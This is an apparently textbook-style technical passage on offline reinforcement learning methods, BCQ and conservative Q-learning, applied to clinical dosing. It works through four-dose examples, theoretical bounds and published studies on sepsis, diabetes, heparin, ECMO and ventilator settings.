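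The number of proposals and the size of the permitted shift determine how far BCQ can depart from the data. BCQ imitates the recorded choices when it has one proposal and no shift, and approaches ordinary Q-learning with very many proposals and unlimited shifts. When Fujimoto's team widened the permitted shift on data from an expert, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable.

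The researchers ran BCQ on the robot experiments in which DDPG had failed, and added a harder one with 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily otherwise. BCQ matched or beat the agent that had produced the data in every task. Behaviour cloning did better than BCQ on pure expert data, as expected, but poorly on the noisy data, where BCQ clearly outperformed the demonstrator. They also tried replacing the generative model with 4 or 10 Q-networks and choosing the actions for which their estimates varied least. This made the value estimates more stable, but the policy still deviated from the expert's actions.

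Insulin doses also vary continuously, and *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* uses this version of BCQ to set them for people with type 1 diabetes.

### The discrete version, for dose levels

Most of the intensive-care studies sort doses into a few levels. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced a simpler BCQ for such short lists of actions in their 2019 Atari benchmark. A network can output the probability of every action on a short list, so the method doesn't need random proposals or shifts.

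The *clinician model* G is a behaviour-cloning network. It takes the patient's state and returns G(a|s), the estimated probability that a clinician would give treatment a. BCQ divides each probability by the largest one in that state and keeps a treatment only if the ratio exceeds a threshold τ:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\,:\,G(a|s)/\max_{\hat a}G(\hat a|s)\,>\,\tau}Q(s,a;\theta)$$

Dividing each treatment's probability by that of the most common treatment makes the test adapt to the state. If clinicians spread their choices evenly over the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, each has a probability of only 4%, but all 25 pass because every ratio is 1. If they give one combination to 40% of patients, any other needs more than 12% to pass a threshold τ of 0.3, so at most four others can. The most common treatment always passes when τ is below 1, so at least one treatment is always allowed.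 In *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, Chun (2026) states the rule with a fixed cut-off on the probability itself. That is easier to explain, but a cut-off of 5% would exclude all 25 treatments in the evenly spread case.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of recorded transitions.
2. For the next state in each transition, compute G for every treatment and drop those whose ratio is τ or less.
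3. Let the main Q-network pick the remaining treatment with the highest Q-value, and read that treatment's value from the target network.
4. Adjust the main network to bring its value for the recorded treatment closer to the target.
5. Adjust G so that it gives the recorded treatments a higher probability.
6. At fixed intervals, copy the main network into the target network.

The target is therefore the one from Double DQN, computed over a shorter list:

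$$y^{\text{BCQ}}=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^{*};\theta^{-}),\qquad a^{*}=\arg\max_{a'\,:\,G(a'|s')/\max_{\hat a}G(\hat a|s')\,>\,\tau}Q(s',a';\theta)$$

Without the clinician model G and the filter, this loop would be Double DQN. G and the Q-network learn at the same time. An untrained G gives all treatments similar probabilities, so the filter allows nearly all of them at first and excludes more as G learns.

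The method suits drug doses, and clinical researchers have used it for blood thinners. Lim, Park and Lee (2024), in *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to six dose levels of heparin with τ at 0.3, the value from the Atari benchmark. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* uses it for warfarin, with clinic visits at irregular intervals.

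### The four doses again

In the four-dose example from the previous section, the high dose had a Q-value of 0.90 but a true value of 0.20. The filter treats the doses as follows.

| Dose | Clinicians' share | Ratio to the commonest | Estimated Q-value | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1 | 0.50 | kept | kept | kept |
| Low | 30% | 0.50 | 0.55 | kept | kept | kept |
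| Medium | 8% | 0.13 | 0.40 | dropped | kept | kept |
| High | 2% | 0.033 | 0.90 | dropped | dropped | kept |

With τ at 0.3, only no drug and the low dose are allowed. The low dose has the higher value and gives the correct target of 0.545. Lowering τ to 0.1 also allows the medium dose, but the target stays the same because that dose has a lower value. At 0.03 the high dose narrowly meets the threshold, and the target rises to 0.842, the same inflated figure as with Double DQN. BCQ does not correct the high dose's Q-value at any of these settings, but at 0.3 and 0.1 it never uses that value.

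The threshold thus moves BCQ between two familiar methods. At τ = 0 every treatment passes and the method is ordinary Q-learning with the Double DQN target. As τ approaches 1, only the commonest treatment passes and the method becomes imitation. (At exactly 1 the strict inequality would remove even that treatment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) avoids the problem by writing the rule as "at least τ".)

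Imitation here means always giving the most common treatment, whereas real clinicians vary. In the example, imitation gives no one the drug, and half the patients survive. About 50% also survive under the clinicians' mixture of doses. BCQ with τ = 0.3 gives everyone the low dose, and 55% survive. The gain comes entirely from choosing the better of two common treatments, which is the only kind of gain the filter allows.

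### A guarantee, and why it does not reach the ICU

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proved that the table version of BCQ converges to the best policy that uses only recorded combinations of state and action. From any state in the data, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The proof requires finitely many states and a deterministic problem, in which an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. It also requires the dataset to be what they call coherent, meaning that every recorded next state also has a recorded action, unless the trajectory ended there. A dataset of whole trajectories always meets this condition.

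The formula for extrapolation error shows why the proof works. In a deterministic problem, one recorded example of an action is enough to remove its local error. A policy that takes only recorded actions therefore has no local error to pass back to earlier states. Ordinary Q-learning on the same data can choose an unrecorded action at any point and lose this protection.

Hospital records are coherent, but they don't meet the theorem's other conditions. Outcomes involve chance, and the table rule accepts any dose on record, even one given to only two patients who both survived by luck. Raw measurements give infinitely many states. Grouping them into 750 clusters makes the number finite, but each cluster mixes different kinds of patients, which makes the outcome of a treatment look even more random. Clinical studies that use the neural version also replace the proof's test of whether an action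 is on record with a threshold on the action's estimated probability. The theorem explains well why the restriction helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular dosing policy will do as well as the clinicians.

### The Atari benchmark of 2019

Fujimoto and colleagues first showed that the discrete version works on nine Atari games. For each game, they trained a DQN agent online for 10 million steps, froze it, and recorded another 10 million steps of its play as the dataset. The agent chose a random move with probability 0.2 in 80% of the episodes and 0.001 in the rest, so that the data also showed how well it could play with almost no random moves. They then trained each offline method on this dataset three times with different random seeds, testing the policy over ten episodes after every 50,000 training steps.

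BCQ beat every other method in all nine games, and its value estimates stayed stable. KL-Control, which gives the policy a bonus for staying near the estimated behaviour policy, often started well and then collapsed as its Q-values diverged in the negative direction.

In most games, however, BCQ only matched the frozen agent playing without its random moves. The researchers concluded that BCQ was closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning. This is unsurprising given the threshold. In a game with six moves, an agent that plays at random one time in five makes its preferred move about 83% of the time and each of the others about 3%. Each of the other moves is therefore only 0.04 times as likely as the preferred one, so a τ of 0.3 excludes them and leaves only the preferred move.

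The game results therefore overstate how well the method suits medicine. The rare moves in that dataset were deliberately added noise, but a clinician often has a reason for giving an unusual dose, and the filter removes the dose anyway.

### Weak points of the filter

BCQ can allow a treatment that clinicians almost never give if G, its model of the clinicians, is inaccurate. Suppose clinicians often give the high dose to mild cases and almost never to severe ones, but G does not distinguish the two groups well. If it estimates 20% for the high dose and 50% for no drug in a severe case, the ratio is 0.4, high enough for BCQ to allow the dose. Fujimoto's robot experiments may show a similar problem. After slight changes to the settings, BCQ's value estimates sometimes became unstable late in training on one task, and the team suspected that the generative model had begun to propose actions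 unlike the data. The policy still performed well, which they attributed to its similarity to imitation. In the Atari benchmark and the heparin study, G also shares some layers with the Q-network, so both may well be wrong about the same patients.

The filter also removes rare treatments that happen to be right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that BCQ can never find the best action if the behaviour policy never took it, however much data there is. The same holds for actions below the threshold. Suppose the medium dose in the example really saved 70% of patients. With 10,000 patients in that state, 800 would have received it, which is ample evidence, but its ratio would still be 0.13 and a threshold of 0.3 would drop it.

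The same property also causes the opposite mistake. If a state has only three patients, two given the high dose and one given nothing, the high dose has a ratio of 1 and passes based on two cases. A neural G would reduce this problem by drawing on similar patients, but the test itself ignores the number of patients.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) made this objection precise in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*. They built small artificial problems in which the data cover the best policy well but a few rare states offer misleading rewards. BCQ filters only on the probability of the action, so it uses values from states that hardly ever occur. Across 100 runs at each dataset size, BCQ's success rate fell as the dataset grew, because the rare events began to appear, and recovered only when the dataset was very large.

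Their remedy is to filter by how often a state and an action occur together. The target gives combinations below a minimum frequency a value of zero, and the final policy avoids them. They proved, without assuming that the problem is deterministic, that the resulting policy comes close to the best policy that uses only well-covered combinations. Zero is the worst possible value in their setting because total reward is never negative. On the sepsis scale from −100 to +100, zero would be a rather good value, so anyone applying the method there would first have to shift the rewards.

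On a pole-balancing task with 10,000 recorded transitions, the method from Liu's team beat both behaviour cloning and unconstrained fitted Q-iteration at every level of noise in the data, which BCQ did not. The team reported each method at its best threshold, which is much easier to choose with a simulator than with patients. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they also added a filter to continuous BCQ that switched off updates from the rarest 2% of states. Plain BCQ outperformed behaviour cloning at first but collapsed as training continued, while the filtered version kept its gains.

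### BCQ with a pessimistic model: loop diuretics

The BCQ filter can also be combined with extra caution about patient states and treatments that rarely occur together in the data. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied drugs that make the kidneys excrete fluid. They used 36,570 University of Michigan hospital admissions from 2015 to 2019 of patients who needed oxygen in their first 24 hours. The decision was whether to give the drug on a given day, and the reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death.

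The team grouped the patients into 60 states and estimated how patients move between them, much as the AI Clinician did. They then solved this model with two restrictions. BCQ excluded treatments that clinicians were unlikely to give, and a *pessimistic* version of the model steered the policy away from combinations of state and treatment with uncertain outcomes. With 60 states and two actions, the development data contain an average of about 1,900 days per combination, compared with about ten windows in the sepsis data. The development data are therefore sufficient to estimate reliably how clinicians treat patients in each state by counting their choices.

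In 36 of the 60 states, the choice made little difference to the predicted outcome, and the final policy left the decision to the clinicians. In another 22, it recommended what most clinicians already did. In the remaining two, it always recommended the drug, which clinicians had given about a third of the time. These recommendations would pass a τ of 0.3, because clinicians chose the drug about half as often as the alternative. With two options, that threshold removes a treatment only if fewer than 23% of patients receive it.

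Lee's team tested the policy on 6,805 admissions from 2019 with weighted importance sampling, which reweights recorded patients by how well their care matches the new policy. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, but the 95% interval for the reduction ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, which narrowly includes zero. Among the 2,152 admissions that passed through one of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.8 points. The second estimate has an effective sample of about 550 patients, or roughly a dozen deaths at 2.2% mortality.

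The team also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. Without the step that defers to clinicians in unimportant states, every policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation data. BCQ and the pessimistic model together did not keep the policies close enough to recorded care for anyone to evaluate them.

### A minimum number of cases: children on ECMO

The 2026 study *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* replaces BCQ's ratio with a count. Its data cover only 78 children, with an average of about 80 hours of records each. Every hour, the policy chooses whether to raise, lower or keep each of four settings, including the heart-lung machine's blood flow and oxygen flow.

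The researchers grouped the hours into 100 clusters of similar states. An action has support in a cluster if clinicians took it there at least 5, 10 or 15 times, depending on the version. The policy gives each unsupported action the same probability that clinicians did, and gives all the remaining probability to the supported action with the highest Q-value. The training targets use the same probabilities.

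In the four-dose example with 100 patients in the state and a minimum of 5, the high dose has only two cases and therefore no support. The policy gives it to 2% of patients, as the clinicians did, and gives the low dose to the other 98%. The target becomes 0.551, which includes only a small part of the error. With 1,000 patients, the high dose has 20 cases and gains support even at a minimum of 15, but those 20 outcomes can also correct its Q-value. A fixed τ would treat the two datasets identically because the high dose makes up 2% of cases in both.

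| Policy | Estimated value (higher is better) | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration, unconstrained | −0.18 | 68% |
| Minimum of 5 cases | −3.04 | 20% |
| Minimum of 10 cases | −3.56 | 11% |
| Minimum of 15 cases | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% |

The count, like τ, controls where the policy falls between imitation and unconstrained learning. Fitted Q evaluation estimates the values using a model trained on the same few children. The policy with the best value in the table departs from recorded care two times out of three, so its value rests largely on extrapolation. The comparison between the constrained policies and imitation is more credible, though the difference is small relative to the uncertainty in a cohort of 78.

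Falling back on the clinicians can also fail when researchers have to estimate the clinicians' habits. Liu's team showed this in one of their artificial problems, where the estimates were poorest in the rare situations in which the rule relied on them. In the ECMO data, each cluster has about 40 hours for training, and clinicians left the settings unchanged in most of them. The estimates for the rarer adjustments therefore come from a handful of cases.

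## How does conservative Q-learning penalise unfamiliar treatments?

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers inflated Q-values, whereas BCQ leaves them unchanged and stops the learner from using them. CQL keeps every treatment available in every state, but during training it penalises treatments whose Q-values are high relative to how often they appear in the records. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It adds about 20 lines of code to an existing deep Q-learning program.

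### The loss

For a short list of actions, CQL adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

$$L(\theta)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a;\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta(\cdot|s)}\big[Q(s,a;\theta)\big]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a;\theta)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

Here β(a|s) is the share of patients in state s to whom clinicians gave treatment a, and y is the usual target. The last term is half the DQN loss. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty, and at α = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning. The target can also come from Double DQN. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025), a study of mobile-phone networks, writes CQL as the Double DQN loss plus the penalty.

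For each recorded window, the penalty is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values of all 25 actions minus the Q-value of the treatment that clinicians gave, and the program averages this over the windows. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. It is never below the highest Q-value in the state and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Minimising it pushes down all the Q-values in the state, the highest one most. The Q-value of the treatment given is subtracted, so minimising the loss pushes it up.

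The penalty in conservative Q-learning only pushes down the estimated value of a treatment that nobody gave in a state. For a common treatment, it pushes the value both down and up, and the squared error also ties that value to recorded outcomes.

Kumar's team derived the log-sum-exp from a more general penalty, the average Q-value under some distribution μ over treatments. They let μ be the distribution that makes this average as high as possible, with a bonus for spreading its choices. The solution is the *softmax* of the Q-values,

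$$\mu(a|s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}$$

which gives each treatment a share that grows with its Q-value. Putting this μ back into the penalty produces the log-sum-exp.

Later papers sometimes print the formula with a wrong sign. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) states the method for costs instead of rewards, and subtracts the log-sum-exp term when it should add it. A network trained on the printed version would learn to underestimate the cost of unfamiliar controls, which is the error CQL is meant to prevent.

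### One update in a table

With a table of Q-values, calculus gives the result of one update exactly. Take a single state and write q for the new value of a treatment and b for its *backed-up value*, the average target that ordinary Q-learning would assign it. The part of the loss that belongs to this state is

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_a e^{q_a}-\sum_a\beta_a q_a\Big)+\tfrac12\sum_a\beta_a\,(q_a-b_a)^2$$

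The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to one treatment's value is that treatment's softmax share μ. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero therefore gives

$$\alpha(\mu_a-\beta_a)+\beta_a(q_a-b_a)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_a=b_a-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu_a}{\beta_a}-1\Big)$$

The update compares how often a learner guided by the Q-values would choose a treatment with how often clinicians chose it. The treatment's value falls below the backed-up value if the learner would choose it more often than clinicians did, and rises above it if less often. The rise is at most α, but the fall can be as large as α(1/β − 1), where β is the fraction of the time clinicians chose the treatment. For a treatment that 2% of patients received, that is 49α.

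If clinicians never gave the treatment, β is zero and the squared error has no term for it, so nothing counters the downward push. When values are stored in a table, the treatment's value keeps falling for as long as training continues, though ever more slowly as μ shrinks. In a neural network, the value also depends on parameters shared with other treatments, which usually stops the fall at some point.

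### The four doses with a penalty

In the four-dose example, the Q-values estimate the chance of survival. The high dose has an estimated chance of 0.90, but its true chance is 0.20. The μ values in the table are computed from these estimates, which serve as the backed-up values.

| Dose | Clinicians' share β | Softmax share μ | μ/β − 1 | Backed-up value | New value, α = 0.05 | New value, α = 1 |
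|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 22% | −0.63 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| Low | 30% | 24% | −0.21 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Medium | 8% | 20% | 1.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | −1.14 |
| High | 2% | 34% | 15.77 | 0.90 | 0.11 | −14.87 |

With α at 0.05, the estimated value of the high dose falls to 0.11, and the low dose correctly ranks highest. The target for the previous window becomes 0.555, close to the correct 0.545. With α at 1, giving no drug ranks highest only because it is the most common choice, even though patients do better on the low dose. The estimated value of giving no drug, 1.13, is also impossible as a chance of survival.

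The right answer comes out only when α lies between about 0.02 and 0.12. Below this range the high dose still wins, and above it no drug does. (Strictly, μ should be the softmax of the new values, not the old ones. Solving that equation numerically for α = 0.05 gives 0.53, 0.55, 0.31 and 0.37, and moves the switch to no drug to about 0.10.)

The useful range of α depends on the scale of the rewards. If survival counted for 100 instead of 1, the Q-value of the low dose would be 5 points above that of no drug. An α of 1 can raise the Q-value of no drug by at most 1 point and lower that of the low dose by at most 2.3, so it could not reverse their order. A value of α from one study is therefore a poor guide for another with different rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as the common range and describes an automatic version that adjusts α during training to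 control the gap between the Q-values of unfamiliar and recorded actions. Kumar's team used automatic tuning for robots, but fixed values for games with few possible moves.

### What the bounds cover

Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty keeps value estimates below the truth. Their simplest result, Theorem 3.1, concerns a version of the penalty that only pushes values down and has no term for the recorded treatments. The update is then q = b − αμ/β, which lowers every value. For a fixed policy π, the estimates $\hat Q^{\pi}$ that training settles on satisfy

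$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)\le Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\alpha\Big[(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\frac{\mu}{\beta}\Big](s,a)+\Big[(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{|D|}}\Big](s,a)$$

The matrix P^π holds the probabilities of moving from one state and treatment to the next under π, and the inverse sums a quantity over all future windows, with discounting. For instance, a penalty of 0.01 in each of 18 windows adds up to about 0.17 at γ = 0.99. The last term allows for chance in the data and is inversely proportional to the square root of |D|, the number of records for each state and treatment. R_max is the largest possible reward, and C depends on how variable the outcomes are.

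If α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the chance term, every learned Q-value is a lower bound on the true one. The theorem assumes that Q-values are stored in a table and that μ includes only treatments clinicians sometimes gave, and it holds with high probability. If the data gave the backed-up values exactly, any α above zero would be enough.

Theorem 3.2 covers the penalty that CQL normally uses, with the term that pushes recorded treatments up, and sets μ equal to π. Its bound applies to the value of the state, the average of the Q-values weighted by how often π chooses each treatment:

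$$\hat V^{\pi}(s)\le V^{\pi}(s)-\alpha\Big[(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\beta}-1\Big]\Big](s)+\Big[(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{|D|}}\Big](s)$$

Here |D| counts the records for each state. The bound cannot cover every Q-value because the update raises treatments that clinicians chose more often than π does. The average still falls, since the average penalty equals

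$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\Big)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a|s)-\beta(a|s))^2}{\beta(a|s)}$$

which is zero if π matches the clinicians exactly and positive otherwise. In the four-dose example with α at 0.05, the estimates for no drug and the low dose, 0.53 and 0.56, are both slightly above their true values of 0.50 and 0.55. But a policy that follows the softmax shares has an estimated value of 0.36, below its true value of 0.39.

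A dosing policy would not follow the softmax shares, however. It would give everyone the low dose, which has the highest value, and the estimate of 0.56 for that policy is too high, though only by 0.01. Theorem 3.3 in the same paper extends the bound to a policy that changes during training, provided that it stays close enough to the softmax. In this example the policy could differ from the softmax on at most 32% of choices, and always giving the low dose differs on 76%, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the treatment rule that a doctor would see.

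For neural networks, Kumar's team proved versions of the bound only under strong simplifications and left a rigorous analysis to later work. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves a newer guarantee for a form of CQL. It assumes that the chosen family of functions contains the true optimal Q-values and can represent the result of every update, but nobody can check either condition on hospital records.

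On simulated robots, Kumar's team could compare a policy's predicted value with the return it earned. The table shows the predicted value minus the actual return for three sets of records from the Hopper robot. The BEAR method, like BCQ, restricts the policy and leaves the Q-values alone.

| Records from | CQL | Penalty that only pushes down | BEAR | Lowest estimate of 20 Q-networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
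| Half-trained and expert agents | −43 | −151 | +66 | +24,050 |
| A mixture of agents | −11 | −23 | +1,399 | +2,470 |
| A half-trained agent | −7 | −157 | +4 | +885,000 |

CQL underestimated in all three cases, and by much less than the version without the upward push.

### A penalty compared with a filter

BCQ excludes any treatment that falls below its threshold τ, while CQL applies a penalty for departing from the records that a good enough outcome can outweigh. Suppose again that the medium dose saves 70% of patients and that 800 of 10,000 patients received it. BCQ with τ at 0.3 excludes it. If the high dose also has its correct value of 0.20, CQL with α at 0.05 gives the medium dose a value of 0.560 and the low dose 0.556, so it narrowly chooses the better treatment. With α at 0.06, it chooses the low dose. Neither method takes account of the number of patients, so 8 in 100 and 800 in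 10,000 give the same CQL penalty and the same BCQ ratio. Kumar's theorems allow a smaller α as the data grow, but the researcher has to reduce it.

CQL also needs no clinician model, which removes one source of error in BCQ. Kumar's team argue that such models are hardest to fit when the data come from many sources, and hospital data come from many doctors. But CQL's penalty is harder to interpret. A doctor can understand BCQ's rule of excluding any dose less than 30% as common as the usual one, whereas an α of 0.5 has no clinical meaning. CQL can also still recommend a dose that clinicians almost never gave if it estimates that the dose's value is high enough.

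The penalty also discourages always choosing the same one of several common treatments, which the filter allows. By Theorem 3.5, training with μ equal to π maximises the return in the data minus α times the distance from the clinicians' policy, summed over the windows. The distance per window is 0.67 for always giving no drug, 2.33 for the low dose, 11.5 for the medium dose, 49 for the high dose and zero for the clinicians' own mixture. If clinicians spread their choices evenly over 25 treatments, always giving the best one would have a distance of 24, even with thousands of patients on each, whereas BCQ would allow all 25 and pick the best.

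The penalty worked well in the original experiments, especially when several agents of different quality had produced the data. On the simulated walking and hopping robots, CQL scored within a small margin of the best earlier method when the records came from a single agent, and sometimes two or three times as high when they came from a mixture. Kumar's team also tested CQL on Agarwal's Atari data. With only 1% of the stored transitions, where unconstrained methods had collapsed, it scored about 14,000 on the game Q\*bert, against fewer than 400 for both QR-DQN and REM. With 10%, it beat both in three of five games.

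CQL gave weaker results on records of human decisions. On four tasks in which people had demonstrated movements of a robot hand, it beat behaviour cloning every time, but three of its four scores were below 10 on a scale where an expert scores 100.

### Too much pessimism

The main criticism of CQL is that it can undervalue good decisions because they are rare in the data. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) mixed the records of an expert robot with those of one that moved at random. Each dataset held a million transitions, and the random share rose in steps from 50% to 90%. CQL's performance fell as that share grew, even though the 90% mixture still contained 100,000 expert transitions. The penalty judges familiarity by what the majority did, so it counts good decisions by a minority as unfamiliar.

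Zhang's team responded by grouping similar transitions and sampling more often from small groups. They also multiplied the term that raises the values of recorded treatments by 1 + δ, where δ grows with the policy's distance from the data up to a fixed limit. In the table version, this raises the value of every treatment in a state by the same amount, αδ, so it changes which states seem worth reaching but not which treatment ranks first within a state.

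Other variants soften the downward push. *SMAC* (2026) describes Calibrated Q-learning, which aims to reduce underestimation by no longer pushing a Q-value down once it has fallen to the return observed from that state. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that CQL's results depend heavily on α and that many of the milder variants need extra components, such as a clinician model or additional networks. Their method keeps the CQL penalty but computes targets from whole recorded trajectories instead of single steps. The resulting Q-values are those of a mixture of the learned policy and the behaviour policy, so they start closer to the data and need a weaker penalty. The method consistently outperformed methods with single-step targets on a standard set of robot tasks. Kim and Oh did not test it on patients.

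In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) used medical records to study this problem. Their diabetes data cover 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 patients in Singapore, with 13 treatment options. The most common option, leaving the treatment unchanged, accounts for 64% of visits, and the rarest for 0.01%. Doctors left treatment unchanged in about half of the visits where blood sugar was above target, which the researchers suggest may reflect short consultations or limited expertise. Their sepsis data come from 18,923 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The most common combination, the lowest level of both, accounts for 27% of time windows, and the rarest for 2%.

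The team resampled the training data before running CQL. *Undersampling* reduces the number of transitions with common treatments, *oversampling* repeats those with rare ones, and the combination gives every treatment the same number. If resampling multiplies a treatment's share by w, the table update becomes

$$q_a=b_a-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu_a}{w_a\beta_a}-1\Big)$$

so the penalty weakens for rare treatments and strengthens for common ones. Patients' responses to each treatment keep the same frequencies in the resampled data.

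In the four-dose example, giving each dose an equal 25% share of the training data would undo much of CQL's protection. With α at 0.05, the high dose would keep a value of 0.88 and the policy would still choose it. The policy would switch to another dose only if α exceeded about 0.9. Oversampling makes the network fit the recorded outcomes of rare treatments more closely, but it adds no new ones. For the rarest diabetes treatment, equal shares mean repeating each transition 776 times on average, so about 80 visits supply a thirteenth of the training data.

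The table shows how often each policy agreed with the clinicians and its weighted importance sampling (WIS) score, where higher is better. The ranges are standard deviations over three random splits of the patients.

| Policy | Diabetes: agreement | Diabetes: WIS score | Sepsis: agreement | Sepsis: WIS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100% | −6.74 ± 3.55 | 100% | 0.095 ± 0.038 |
| Double DQN | 1.5% | −3.06 ± 1.58 | not reported | not reported |
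| CQL, α = 1 | 62.5% | 3.65 ± 0.98 | 30.1% | 0.175 ± 0.018 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 5.53 ± 1.02 | 31.3% | 0.203 ± 0.075 |
| CQL, undersampling | 43.6% | 5.08 ± 1.06 | 28.0% | 0.191 ± 0.053 |
| CQL, equal shares | 41.3% | 5.72 ± 0.39 | 25.3% | 0.210 ± 0.035 |

By contrast, Double DQN agreed with doctors in only 1.5% of diabetes visits and recommended more treatment in 97.5% of the visits with high blood sugar. It also broke safety rules more often than CQL. One rule forbids starting metformin-type drugs in patients with severely reduced kidney function. Double DQN followed it in 90% of cases, compared with 99.3% for CQL at α = 1.

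The case for resampling is weaker. Nambiar and colleagues conclude that it works better than lowering α, but the gains from resampling to equal shares were well within the spread (5.72 against 5.53 in diabetes and 0.210 against 0.203 in sepsis). Undersampling alone scored below α = 0.1 in both diseases. A smaller α may therefore do as well as resampling, and the team tried no value below 0.1. The other four values they tried ranged from 0.5 to 1. With their sepsis rewards of +1 and −1, the policy in the four-dose example would switch to the most common treatment at an α of about 0.26, so all four values could have been strong enough to let frequency outweigh outcomes. But agreement in sepsis barely changed between α = 1 and α = 0.1, so the penalty was probably not the only influence on that policy.

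Resampling also relies on the assumption that common treatments are overused. That is plausible for diabetes visits with high blood sugar. But many sepsis patients get no vasopressor because their blood pressure doesn't require one, so a policy that gives vasopressors more often may give them to patients who don't need them.

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, measures unfamiliarity by distance. The method, *geometric pessimism*, places every recorded pair of state and treatment in a common space and measures each pair's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours. The 30% of pairs with the closest neighbours incur no penalty. For the rest, the method reduces the reward by an amount that grows with this distance. It does this once, before training, so it needs much less computation than CQL does for robots, where CQL has to sample actions at every step to estimate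 the log-sum-exp. The saving matters little for 25 dose combinations, because the network already returns all 25 Q-values and the program only has to add up their exponentials.

Wanjari's method, geometric pessimism, adds the penalty to implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from recorded treatments and does not estimate the value of any others. The penalty therefore falls on unusual patients and rare treatments in the data, the same bias that critics find in CQL. On sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, the method agreed with clinicians in 64% of windows, compared with 69% for plain IQL. At the end of the stay it agreed in 86%, compared with 75% for IQL. Wanjari interprets this as the method departing strategically from clinicians in mid-course and showing sound judgement at the critical moment. But agreement with clinicians does not measure patient outcomes, and the end-of-stay figures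 include patients who died. The reported improvement over the clinicians, 0.014 compared with −0.017 for IQL, is calculated from each method's own Q-values. Wanjari compares the method with CQL only in the robot experiments, where it scored 99 to CQL's 83 on Hopper and about the same on two other robots.

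## What does each method recommend when trained on the same patients?

BCQ's filter and CQL's penalty should keep a learned policy near recorded care, while an unconstrained method trained on the same patients should stray from it. Several studies on MIMIC data allow a check. They count the treatments each policy recommends and estimate how well its patients would have done, since those outcomes can't be observed. The estimates come from fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which learns a Q-function for the finished policy, or from weighted importance sampling (WIS). Both methods become unreliable when a policy departs far from what clinicians did.

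### Ventilator settings

The closest comparison of CQL with Double DQN is DeepVent, a ventilation system that Kondrup and colleagues first posted in 2022. Both methods used the same code and the same MIMIC-III patients, so the main difference between them is CQL's penalty. Every four hours during the first 72 hours of ventilation, the policy chooses three settings: PEEP, the pressure that remains in the lungs at the end of a breath; FiO2, the share of oxygen in the air supplied; and tidal volume, the amount of air per breath, adjusted for the patient's ideal weight. Each setting has seven levels, giving 343 combinations. The reward is +1 if the patient survives for 90 days and −1 otherwise, and one version adds small rewards along the way. The penalty's weight, α, was set to 0.1 after a search over five values from 0.05 to 2.

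| Setting | Physicians | CQL | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEEP (cmH2O) | Mostly 0–5 | Mostly 0–5 | Spread over all levels, up to 15 |
| FiO2 | Often 35–50% or above 55% | Often 35–50% or above 55% | Mostly levels that physicians rarely used |
| Tidal volume (ml/kg) | Rarely above 15 | Mostly 5–7.5 | Often above 15 |

The usual target for tidal volume is 4 to 8 ml/kg, and volumes above 15 are associated with more lung injury and more deaths. High PEEP can also cause complications, such as air leaking into the space around the lung. Double DQN's unusual recommendations therefore carry known risks. CQL had no rule about safe settings, but it stayed in the normal range because the physicians in the data mostly did.

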